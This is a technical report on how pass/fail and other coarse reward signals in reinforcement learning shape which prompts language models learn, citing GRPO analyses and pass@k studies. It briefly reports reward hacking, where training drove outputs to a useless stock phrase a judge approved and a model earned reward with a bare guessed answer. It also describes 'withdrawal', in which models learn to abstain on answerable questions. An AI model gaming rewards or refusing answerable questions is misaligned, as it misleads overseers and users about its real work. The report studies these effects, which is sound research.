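# How coarse reward signals shape which inputs trained models handle well

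## What is a coarse reward, and when does it misprice an input?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, with a score called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming and to shape how the model answers people. A coarse reward can take only a few values, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so outputs of different quality receive the same score. This often does little harm. On some inputs, though, every answer the model can produce gets the same score, or a mediocre answer scores the same as an excellent one, and the reward is then too low or too high.

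### One training step

Training starts from a prompt in a dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a request to add up all the prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. It writes several answers to the same prompt, each called a rollout. Suppose it writes four, three ending in 77 and one in 75. A short program extracts the final number from each, compares it with 77 and returns the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0.

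The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward of the group, which is 0.75. What remains is the advantage: +0.25 for each correct rollout and −0.75 for the wrong one. The update changes the model's parameters $\theta$ according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout and $A$ its advantage. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable, so a positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout and a negative one lowers it. Methods built on this rule go by the name of policy gradient. A popular one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Many recipes add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from.

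Because of the baseline, only differences in reward between rollouts on the same prompt affect the update. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change it. GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation that both end in 77 are reinforced equally.

### Where the score comes from

For tasks without a clear right answer, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. It learns from judgements, usually pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system picked the better one. The standard version assigns each response a number $r$ and is trained so that $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, matches the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response to the rejected one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and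 colleagues, 2026) contrasts these continuous scores with the two-valued scores that programs typically return, and shows how to convert the former into the latter by setting scores above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0. Researchers disagree about whether this discards information or noise.

The program-based alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, introduced the term for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct output and none otherwise. Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recalls that the method was going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. However, a checker can do more than compare an output with an answer key. Unit tests, for example, can accept many different correct programs. *Checking the Checkers*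 (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that DeepSeek-R1 popularised the approach and that it now underpins most open reasoning models.

Pass or fail is the plainest of the common coarse schemes:

- Pass or fail. A model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and a program runs it against three known values. If all three match, the reward is 1; if any fails, it is 0. A function with one slip scores the same as one that does not run at all. Some developers pay by the share of tests passed instead, which is a finer reward.
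- Right, wrong or abstained. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, pay +1 for a correct answer to a factual question, 0 for an admission of not knowing and −1 for a wrong answer.
- Levels, as in star ratings and graded rubrics. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a person one stretch of a learner's behaviour and ask for a grade, for instance on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Their method then places boundaries between the grades along a continuous scale of estimated quality.
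- Thumbs up or down. This is a rating scale with two levels, the smallest number that White and colleagues allow.
- Allow or refuse. A label marks a request as one to answer or one to decline, and the score depends on whether the model did so. A careful partial answer, say one that explains why two cleaning products are dangerous together without giving quantities, has no category of its own.

### Coarse and sparse

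A reward is sparse when it arrives rarely, typically once, at the end of a long output. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on spreading rewards over a chain of reasoning, describes the usual case, in which the model gets a reward for the final output and no immediate reward for writing another thought. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces sparse feedback to the practice of treating a whole response as one action with one reward.

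A reward is coarse if its score can take only a few values and sparse if it is given infrequently, and it can be one without the other. A process reward model often labels each step of a solution correct, neutral or incorrect, so its feedback is frequent but coarse. A standard reward model gives one continuous score for the whole response, which makes its feedback sparse but fine. Pass-or-fail RLVR is both sparse and coarse, which is probably why writers confuse the two terms. Lambert, for example, explains why sparse rewards make updates noisy by pointing to samples that score 0 or 1 rather than clustering closely, which describes coarseness. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because grading every step does not help to separate a fair proof from an elegant one if every step in both is marked "correct".

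### Mispricing an output

Suppose each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true worth $w(x,y)$ on the same scale as the reward. Mispricing is the score of the output's category minus that worth:

$$m(x,y) = r(x,y) - w(x,y).$$

In this example, three rollouts on one prompt are worth 0.2, 0.55 and 0.95, and the pass mark is 0.5. The table shows each rollout's score, its mispricing, and two advantages, one computed from the scores and the other from the true worths, with the group average as the baseline.

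| Worth | Score | Mispricing | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.37 |
| 0.55 | 1 | +0.45 | +0.33 | −0.02 |
| 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.33 | +0.38 |

The problem is the middle row, where the output's worth is very slightly below average. Training should leave that output roughly alone, but the coarse reward pushes the policy toward it as strongly as toward the best output in the group, because both fall in the same category. The coarse reward still moves the policy away from the worst answer, and faster than the true worths would, but it gives no reason to prefer an output worth 0.95 to one worth 0.55.

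The closest published idea to this one is reward error, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with a ground truth reward that exactly captures the intended behaviour, and counts every disagreement between the two as an error. Mispricing is the signed size of such an error when it is caused by having to fit the output into a category.

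One difficulty with this definition is that somebody has to decide what outputs are worth. Wei and colleagues score their models by accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers, with abstentions weighted 0 by default, but they let that weight depend on the needs of the deployment. With the default weights, "I don't know" is worth 0, so a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer misprices it by one point. In their experiments, models trained with such a reward almost stopped abstaining. A quiz application that gains nothing from an honest "I don't know" might value it at −1, and then the same reward would not misprice it.

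In the example above, the checker worked perfectly and the errors came from rounding, but real checkers also put outputs in the wrong category. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, as 0.5 is to 1/2. These mistakes can be concentrated on particular inputs. One verifier in their survey rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. When a hard problem keeps scoring 0, the cause may be a coarse scale or a bad checker, and a finer scale would fix only the first.

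### From outputs to inputs

An input is underpriced when even the best outputs that the current policy can reach, in the number of rollouts a training run allows, score too low. The same prompt can therefore be underpriced early in training and correctly priced later. For example, if the pass mark is still 0.5 and the policy's answers to a prompt have a true quality between 0.1 and 0.45, every rollout scores 0. The average is then also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, although its best answer is more than four times as good as its worst.

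*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) shows the extreme case in a small experiment on sorting words into categories. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise stayed essentially at zero for 100,000 episodes, because exact matches were too rare for the model to learn from. A graded reward, based on how close the output was in meaning, rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. This shows that the outputs differed in ways the exact-match reward could not detect, but it does not prove that the model ended up with more exact matches, because the two rewards measure different things.

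A coarse reward overprices an input when it scores poor outputs too high. If the policy's answers to another prompt range in quality from 0.55 to 0.95, they all pass, all advantages are again 0, and training doesn't push the policy to improve on 0.55. So an input can lose its training signal when all its answers pass as well as when they all fail.

The theory of Shang and colleagues gives a reason why it matters whether an output that is scored too low is the best one available. They find that a wrong score below the policy's initial average reward usually does no harm, because outputs in that range were not going to gain probability anyway. The exception is an output with the highest true reward. On most prompts, then, giving 0 to an answer worth 0.45 does little harm, since training can move probability to something better, but the exception applies when 0.45 is the best available. Their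 proofs cover a simplified policy with a single input and exact gradients, and "best available to the policy" is a looser condition than theirs, so this supports the distinction without settling how large the effect is in a real language model.

### Three forms of avoidance

Mispriced inputs can lead to three outcomes. The names for these outcomes, like "mispricing", are this report's working definitions, and the literature has no settled vocabulary for the group. None of these terms implies that a model dislikes an input or plans around it.

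Neglect is a form of avoidance that occurs during training. An input provides little or no learning signal, so the model's performance on it stalls, or falls as updates from other inputs change the shared parameters. The model still attempts the input when given it.

Withdrawal is avoidance in behaviour, where the model abstains, refuses or hedges on an input. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, describes how it can arise under the +1, 0, −1 scheme. Early in training, many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then scores best, and each such group makes it more likely, possibly before the policy has sampled any correct answers.

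Steering is a form of avoidance in which the learner influences which inputs it receives. For example, a coding agent that chooses its next task from a list of open bug reports could come to pick the kinds of bugs whose fixes tend to pass.

A model trained on a fixed set of prompts can show neglect and withdrawal but cannot learn steering. In the standard setup, as Lambert notes, prompts come from a dataset and the model's completion does not define the next prompt. Training maximises

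$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

and the parameters $\theta$ appear only in the distribution of outputs. The distribution of prompts, $D$, does not depend on them, so no update can raise the average reward by making a badly paid prompt rarer. Developers do remove prompts themselves, for instance by keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. That produces neglect of the discarded problems, but the developer did the selecting. The argument also stops at the edge of the single exchange. In a long conversation or an agent's task, what the model does now affects what it sees next.

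### Avoidance and reward hacking

Reward hacking is the better-known failure of imperfect rewards. Training drives up the proxy reward by favouring outputs that the proxy scores too highly, while performance on the intended task turns out poor. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against an AI judge that tended to approve responses opening with a stock phrase of reasoning. Because the judge rewarded these responses, training made them more likely, and by the end 94.26% of the model's outputs were just the useless text "Thought Process:".

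With neglect, by contrast, the reward on the affected prompts stays flat, and no particular output gains from it. Withdrawal is harder to distinguish from hacking. If a model could have learned to answer a question, and "I don't know" is worth less there than the 0 it receives, then the reward overvalues abstaining, and a policy that drifts towards it is both avoiding the question and exploiting the reward.

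## Why does pass/fail scoring give no lesson on some prompts?

An update depends only on differences in reward among a prompt's rollouts, so a prompt scored pass or fail contributes nothing when its rollouts all pass or all fail. The prompt's pass rate $p$, the probability that a single rollout passes, determines how often this happens and how much the prompt influences the update otherwise.

### One success in eight

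With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a fraction $\hat p$ of the rollouts pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. The advantage then has only two possible values, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe show in *Goldilocks RL* (2026):

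$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

In a group of 8 with one success, $\hat p$ is 1/8. The success gets $\sqrt 7$, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had passed, the values would have been +1 and −1. So GRPO pushes harder towards a correct answer when it is rare. (These figures use the convention in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

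If that one successful attempt had failed too, every reward would equal the mean, and the standard deviation would be 0. Implementations typically mask or skip such a prompt, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). A single lucky sample can therefore determine whether a prompt produces the scheme's strongest push or none.

A group of rollouts with identical scores can still change the model if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems, for each of which the starting model's 512 rollouts had either all passed or all failed. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The penalty held the model near its starting point, regardless of whether its answers were correct.

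### How often a group has no contrast

All $G$ rollouts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

The table is symmetric, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99 is as likely to produce a usable group as one with a pass rate of 0.01. With 8 rollouts, a prompt at 0.01 produces a usable group about once in 13 visits. A prompt at 0.001 does so about once in 125 visits, which may be more than it gets in a training run. Larger groups help a lot at 0.1 but very little at 0.001.

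A prompt that has earned no reward so far may still be solvable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) looked at 218 hard mathematics prompts on which at least one of five training runs had recorded no reward. Given 128 tries at each, the model solved 116 of the prompts at least once.

The formula also helps check explanations of stalled training. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a source supports a claim and to set out its evidence and reasoning in a fixed format. With a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise, the model made no progress in 350 steps. They explain that five to seven of the eight rollouts in a typical group scored 0, which left all advantages near zero. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages in such groups well away from zero, and a lone success gets an advantage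 of +2.65. They put the initial pass rate at about 0.37, and if every prompt had that rate, only about 2.5% of groups would have zero variance.

They also report that the standard deviation had shrunk to about 0.05 by the end. A single group of 8 can't have that value, because the smallest possible value above zero is 0.33. If the figure is an average over groups, then in at least 85% of them the attempts must have all passed or all failed. Perhaps the prompts had split into some that nearly always passed and others that nearly always failed. That would explain the stall, but the mechanism is different from having a few successes among many failures.

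### How much a prompt counts

Prompts with mixed groups do not all have the same influence. Let $\hat g_1$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the rollouts that pass, and $\hat g_0$ the average over those that fail. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group mean, a pass gets $1-\hat p$ and a failure gets $-\hat p$. Averaging over the group then gives

$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\hat g_1 - (1-\hat p)\,\hat p\,\hat g_0 = \hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\hat g_1 - \hat g_0).$$

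The factor in front is the prompt's weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) derives this weight for RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each reward with the mean of the other rollouts. RLOO's update is the one above, apart from a constant. GRPO also divides by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, which leaves a weight of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$.

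At a pass rate of 0.5 the RLOO weight is 0.25, and at 0.01 it is 0.0099, a ratio of about 25. For GRPO the weights are 0.5 and 0.0995, a ratio of about 5. Both ratios are calculated as if the pass fraction in the group equaled the true pass rate, which for GRPO is accurate only when groups are very large. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give an exact formula for finite groups, and by that formula GRPO's ratio with 8 rollouts is about 18. GRPO amplifies rare successes, but at a pass rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of 8 contain no successes.

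The gradient depends on $\hat g_1 - \hat g_0$ as well as the weight, and this difference also varies between prompts. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the GRPO gradient that is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. This limits how much prompts near those extremes can contribute on average, but it does not guarantee that a prompt with $p = 0.5$ contributes much. They describe their analysis as a simplified intuition.

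The low weight that RLOO gives hard prompts correctly reflects the slope of the average pass rate. When correct answers are very rare, a small parameter change barely affects how often the model gives one, so other prompts offer more improvement per update. Davis and Recht show that GRPO maximises a different function of the pass rate $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steeper when $p$ is near 0 or 1. They see no reason to prefer any rescaling over plain $p$, since a sufficiently flexible policy maximises all of them by answering every prompt correctly.

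That argument describes where training would end up given enough updates, but real runs stop earlier. Heckel and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. With a method that gives hard prompts extra weight, average accuracy rose from about 0.025 to 0.8, yet at step 220 many prompts still had few correct answers in 16 attempts. They report that the distribution was much the same under the other methods at that step, and that GRPO and RLOO then levelled off at an average accuracy of about 0.74.

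### When every answer passes

Losing the signal is a problem even on a prompt that the model always solves, because a prompt usually has many correct outputs and a pass-or-fail reward is the same for any mixture of them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that infinitely many distributions achieve the maximum expected reward of 1. He calls this a degeneracy because the objective is flat across them.

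His toy example has five possible outputs. Three are correct, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The two wrong ones have 0.25 each. One perfect policy drops the wrong outputs and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Another always gives the first correct output. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor keeping three ways of solving the problem over keeping one.

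A flat objective does not by itself destroy variety, but training can lose it on the way up. In the simplest policy, each output has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Following the gradient of expected reward then raises the score of a correct output $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,(1-p).$$

In Dymetman's example, the output with probability 0.22 would gain 2.2 times as fast as the one with probability 0.10, although both are correct. The leading solution pulls further ahead until $p$ reaches 1. The updates then stop, and the reward does nothing to restore the probability that the other solutions lost. A language model's outputs share parameters, so they follow this pattern less exactly. In practice, losing alternative solutions could lower pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct, because pass@k depends on the model having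 more than one approach to try.

In theory, a KL penalty removes the degeneracy. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explains that the optimum for a 0/1 reward with this penalty multiplies the starting probability of every correct completion by the same factor, so correct completions keep their relative frequencies. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ goes to zero, this optimum approaches the first perfect policy above, with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

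Real models may not be able to represent that policy exactly, and when $\beta$ is small, the best policy they can represent can be quite different. Dymetman compares one policy that is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the original proportions with another that is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With his numbers, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, because the five extra points of accuracy then outweigh the penalty for lost variety. He argues that the same pressure drives language models towards a few solutions. The evidence for this is a small artificial example and an argument about optimisation, so it is weaker than the proof that the reward is flat. Some recipes omit the KL penalty, which leaves only the flat objective.

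### Progress carried over from other prompts

A prompt with no gradient of its own can still improve, because all prompts share the model's parameters and an update from one prompt can change the answers to another. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a puzzle. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given end point. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the path, and training on these graphs alone left its success rate at zero.

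Three more elaborate methods also failed, including two that score individual reasoning steps. One of these, VinePPO, values a step by how often new rollouts from that point succeed. Since none succeeded, every step had the same value, and the step scores provided no more information than the pass/fail score.

Prakash and Buvanesh then replaced half of the training set with graphs of five branches and five nodes, and the model learned to solve the hard ones. Another model, which they trained only on the smaller graphs, reached about 65% on the large ones. A model can therefore learn to solve prompts that give it no gradient, although they caution that mathematics or programming may behave differently.

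Davis and Recht state that fine-tuning cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers. That holds when every prompt in the training set is out of reach, but not for one unreachable prompt among others that the model can sometimes solve.

What a model learns depends heavily on which other prompts are present in training. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a large graph and then committed to an answer. When they mixed in paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking. Neither mixture helped with the hard task, but a mixture of all the types did, even though it included the very easy graphs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that overlap between the features of two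 prompts governs which strategies transfer but does not by itself predict whether the target prompt benefits.

A usable gradient does not guarantee good progress either. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) identified hard mathematics prompts on which models barely improved despite producing correct rollouts. Training with one correct and seven incorrect rollouts per prompt did not close the gap with other hard prompts. The gradients from the correct rollouts on the prompts that barely improved also pointed in different directions from those of the rest of the training set, which suggests that progress on other prompts carries over to them poorly.

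The label "unlearnable" is too strong, since Chakma and colleagues found that these prompts do improve, at roughly a third of the rate of the hard prompts that Chen and colleagues call learnable. They also point out that hard prompts supply fewer correct rollouts, which makes their gradients noisier and therefore less alike. In the original comparison, easy prompts had 2.3 times the gradient similarity of the "unlearnable" ones, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues matched the number of correct rollouts. Some real difference seems to remain, but its cause is unresolved.

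Even when a prompt goes from no successes to its first, the change may be due to chance. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, tracked 1,024 training prompts and counted one as solved if any of 64 rollouts was correct. In one set of runs, an average of 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.01 has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 tries, so it would switch between the two labels about half the time without any learning. On a separate set of difficult problems that the model had not trained on, an average of 12 of 134 unsolved prompts became solved, while about 5 went back. This is better evidence that learning from other prompts carried over, though the numbers are small.

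## Do models trained on pass/fail scores fall behind on hard problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute over this question by giving language models many attempts at each problem, both before RLVR (the base models) and after it. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

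Both results can hold at once because pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ are sensitive to changes on different problems. Suppose a base model has pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01 on a test's two problems, and training raises the first to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from about 0.26 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.51, because the base model solved the second problem at least once in most sets of 256 attempts and the trained model almost never does. A fall in pass@256 therefore points to losses on problems that the model solves only rarely.

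Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, without teaching it new ways to reason. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) interpret the curves differently, arguing that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, which a base model can accumulate over many attempts when a program checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing was rare in this small sample.

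Another objection, from a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, is that training makes a model's answers less varied. Its pass@k could then fall at large $k$ even if its best reasoning had improved. This is harder to rule out, because a model that learned nothing new can have the same total pass@k as one that learned to solve some new problems but stopped solving a larger number of others.

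### Problems gained and problems lost

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on individual problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with 8 rollouts per problem. They gave the base model and several checkpoints 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other tests.

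The base model failed 265 of these problems on every attempt. The trained model could solve 70 of them at least once after 2 epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. Of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, the trained model could no longer solve 152 after 20 epochs. Overall, it could then solve 114 fewer problems than the base model, or 11.7% of all the problems.

Some of these changes are luck. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if a problem's pass rate had stayed the same and the two sets of attempts produced five successes in total, all five would be in the second set only about 3% of the time. By epoch 20, the trained model had solved 3 of the 38 gains at least five times, while the base model had solved 32 of the 152 losses at least five times. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses this large should be about equally common, so the evidence for real losses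 is much stronger than for real gains. These results all come from a single training run.

The losses grew late in training. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining. For a problem with pass rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

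The slope of pass@256 with respect to the pass rate is about 20 at a pass rate of 0.01 and practically zero at 1/8. Training further on a problem that the model already solves one time in eight therefore barely improves pass@256, but the updates still concentrate probability on the answers that the policy already favours. One success in 8 rollouts is a noisy sign that the pass rate is this high. Averaging over that uncertainty gives an expected slope of 0.27 after one success and 8.73 after none, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

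*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) sorts problems by the base model's pass rate and predicts that GRPO will do the most damage where that rate is between about 0.002 and 0.10. At the lower bound, the base model has about a 40% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. A study of 3,000 prompts with three random seeds was consistent with this prediction.

Pass@k does not fall on every task. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, reported lasting gains on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike the model's earlier training data, but plateaus on others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem meant to account for both findings. Under the theorem, the base model must overtake the trained one at large $k$ if the losses extend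 to a finely graded tail of very hard problems, and otherwise does not. The outcome would then depend on which problems a test contains.

### Training on only easy or only hard problems

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty by training separate models on easy and hard problems. The experiments used 7,500 competition problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 16 rollouts per problem. Training on the full mixture mostly improved performance on the easy problems. Training on only the hard problems barely raised the reward, even on those problems.

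This result comes partly from how they labelled the problems. They first trained a model on all the problems, dropped the ones it still never solved, and sorted the rest by the trained model's accuracy. A problem therefore counted as hard partly because the first run had failed to improve accuracy on it. A second run also made little progress on the hard problems, which shows that the difficulty is repeatable, but not that a low initial pass rate caused it.

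The effect on pass@128 was different. The table gives percentages after training on each set. It includes a repeat with a Llama model of the same size, for which no easy-only run was reported.

| Model and test | Base | All problems | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 68.8 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, Minerva | 53.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
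| Llama, OlympiadBench | 61.0 | 50.4 | – | 57.8 |
| Llama, Minerva | 51.4 | 51.0 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 91.3 | 83.4 | – | 89.1 |

Hard-only training beat training on everything in all six rows, but it beat the base model in only three, and by small margins. The gain on MATH-500 was one problem in 500. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is safer to conclude that hard-only training avoided most of the accuracy loss. Nguyen and colleagues also measured smaller gradients on harder problems, so hard-only training may have avoided the loss partly by changing the model less.

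They then extended hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 and average accuracy on MATH-500 both fell because the model was forgetting easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on the problems the base model had never solved. Some rise is expected when problems are selected for having no recorded successes, but training on the full set didn't produce a comparable rise.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a less favourable result for hard problems, which it defines as those the starting model failed in all of 8 attempts. Training on medium-difficulty problems improved single-attempt accuracy the most, and training on hard ones improved it the least. A mixture of easy and medium problems did better than the full dataset. In one comparison, training on the hard problems alone gave 65.0% on MATH-500 and 15.8% on Minerva,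 compared with 72.2% and 25.4% for the full dataset. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since Nguyen and colleagues measured success over 128 attempts and excluded problems that the model never learned to solve.

Experiments that trained models on a single problem suggest why hard problems are risky. The researchers trained 30 models on one problem each, with ten models at each of three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard). Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved test accuracy, while the effect of training on a hard one ranged from clear improvement to severe damage. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry question with just "40" and earned the full reward because the answer was correct, even though it gave no derivation.

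A pass/fail reward gives a correct guess the same score as a sound derivation. On an easy problem, sound derivations usually outnumber guesses. When nearly every rollout fails, the only one that passes may be a guess, and GRPO reinforces a lone success most strongly. A hard problem can therefore provide a signal only rarely and still reinforce a bad answer too strongly when it does.

In the same study, researchers looked for these differences inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They counted features that became much more associated with a fixed list of reasoning words in one training run but not in the others. They found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard.

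Hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened ones that respond to surface details, such as the letters that name points in a geometry problem, so the larger number does not mean that hard problems taught better reasoning. Medium problems strengthened features linked to drawing conclusions and checking proofs, and easy problems strengthened those linked to direct calculation and short answers. These descriptions are based on which words activate a feature, so they are weaker evidence of what the model has learned than the accuracy results are.

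### The same reward from two starting points

None of these results separates the effect of the reward from that of the model's earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues separated the two in a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a classifier on a skewed sample in which the $i$-th most common digit appeared with probability proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, so the most common digit was about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained the classifier further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise.

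The pre-trained classifier's pass@k shrank when the GRPO data contained mostly common digits or an even mixture. With mostly rare digits, it rose at first and then fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. When the classifier started from random weights, pass@k did not shrink on any of the three datasets. Every run used the same two reward values, so a coarse reward alone does not make pass@k shrink.

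Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. More skewed pre-training delayed progress on the rare digits and led GRPO to change fewer parameters, which fits this explanation.

But the two starting points also differ in their pass rates. A classifier with random weights typically spreads its probability fairly evenly over the ten digits, so it would name a rare digit correctly about a tenth of the time, and a group of 8 guesses would contain a success 57% of the time. A classifier pre-trained on skewed data may almost never guess a rare digit, so nearly all its groups would contain only failures and provide no gradient. This missing gradient may explain the harm from pre-training. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give both classifiers the same initial pass rate on rare digits.

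For language models, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether RLVR leaves the pre-trained representations largely in place. They approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its base model:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after training. If this works well, training has mostly adjusted how the model uses its existing features. The mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning. For two models trained to imitate worked solutions, it was 12.7 and 17.9. These are public models with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. It also doesn't show that the small change is what holds back hard problems.

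### Which explanation fits the losses?

Performance on a hard problem stalls when the problem provides no gradient. Zhou attributes any decline to updates from easier problems, which make the policy less varied. If those updates make the rare correct approach too unlikely for any rollout to sample, the model gets no reward that would reinforce it.

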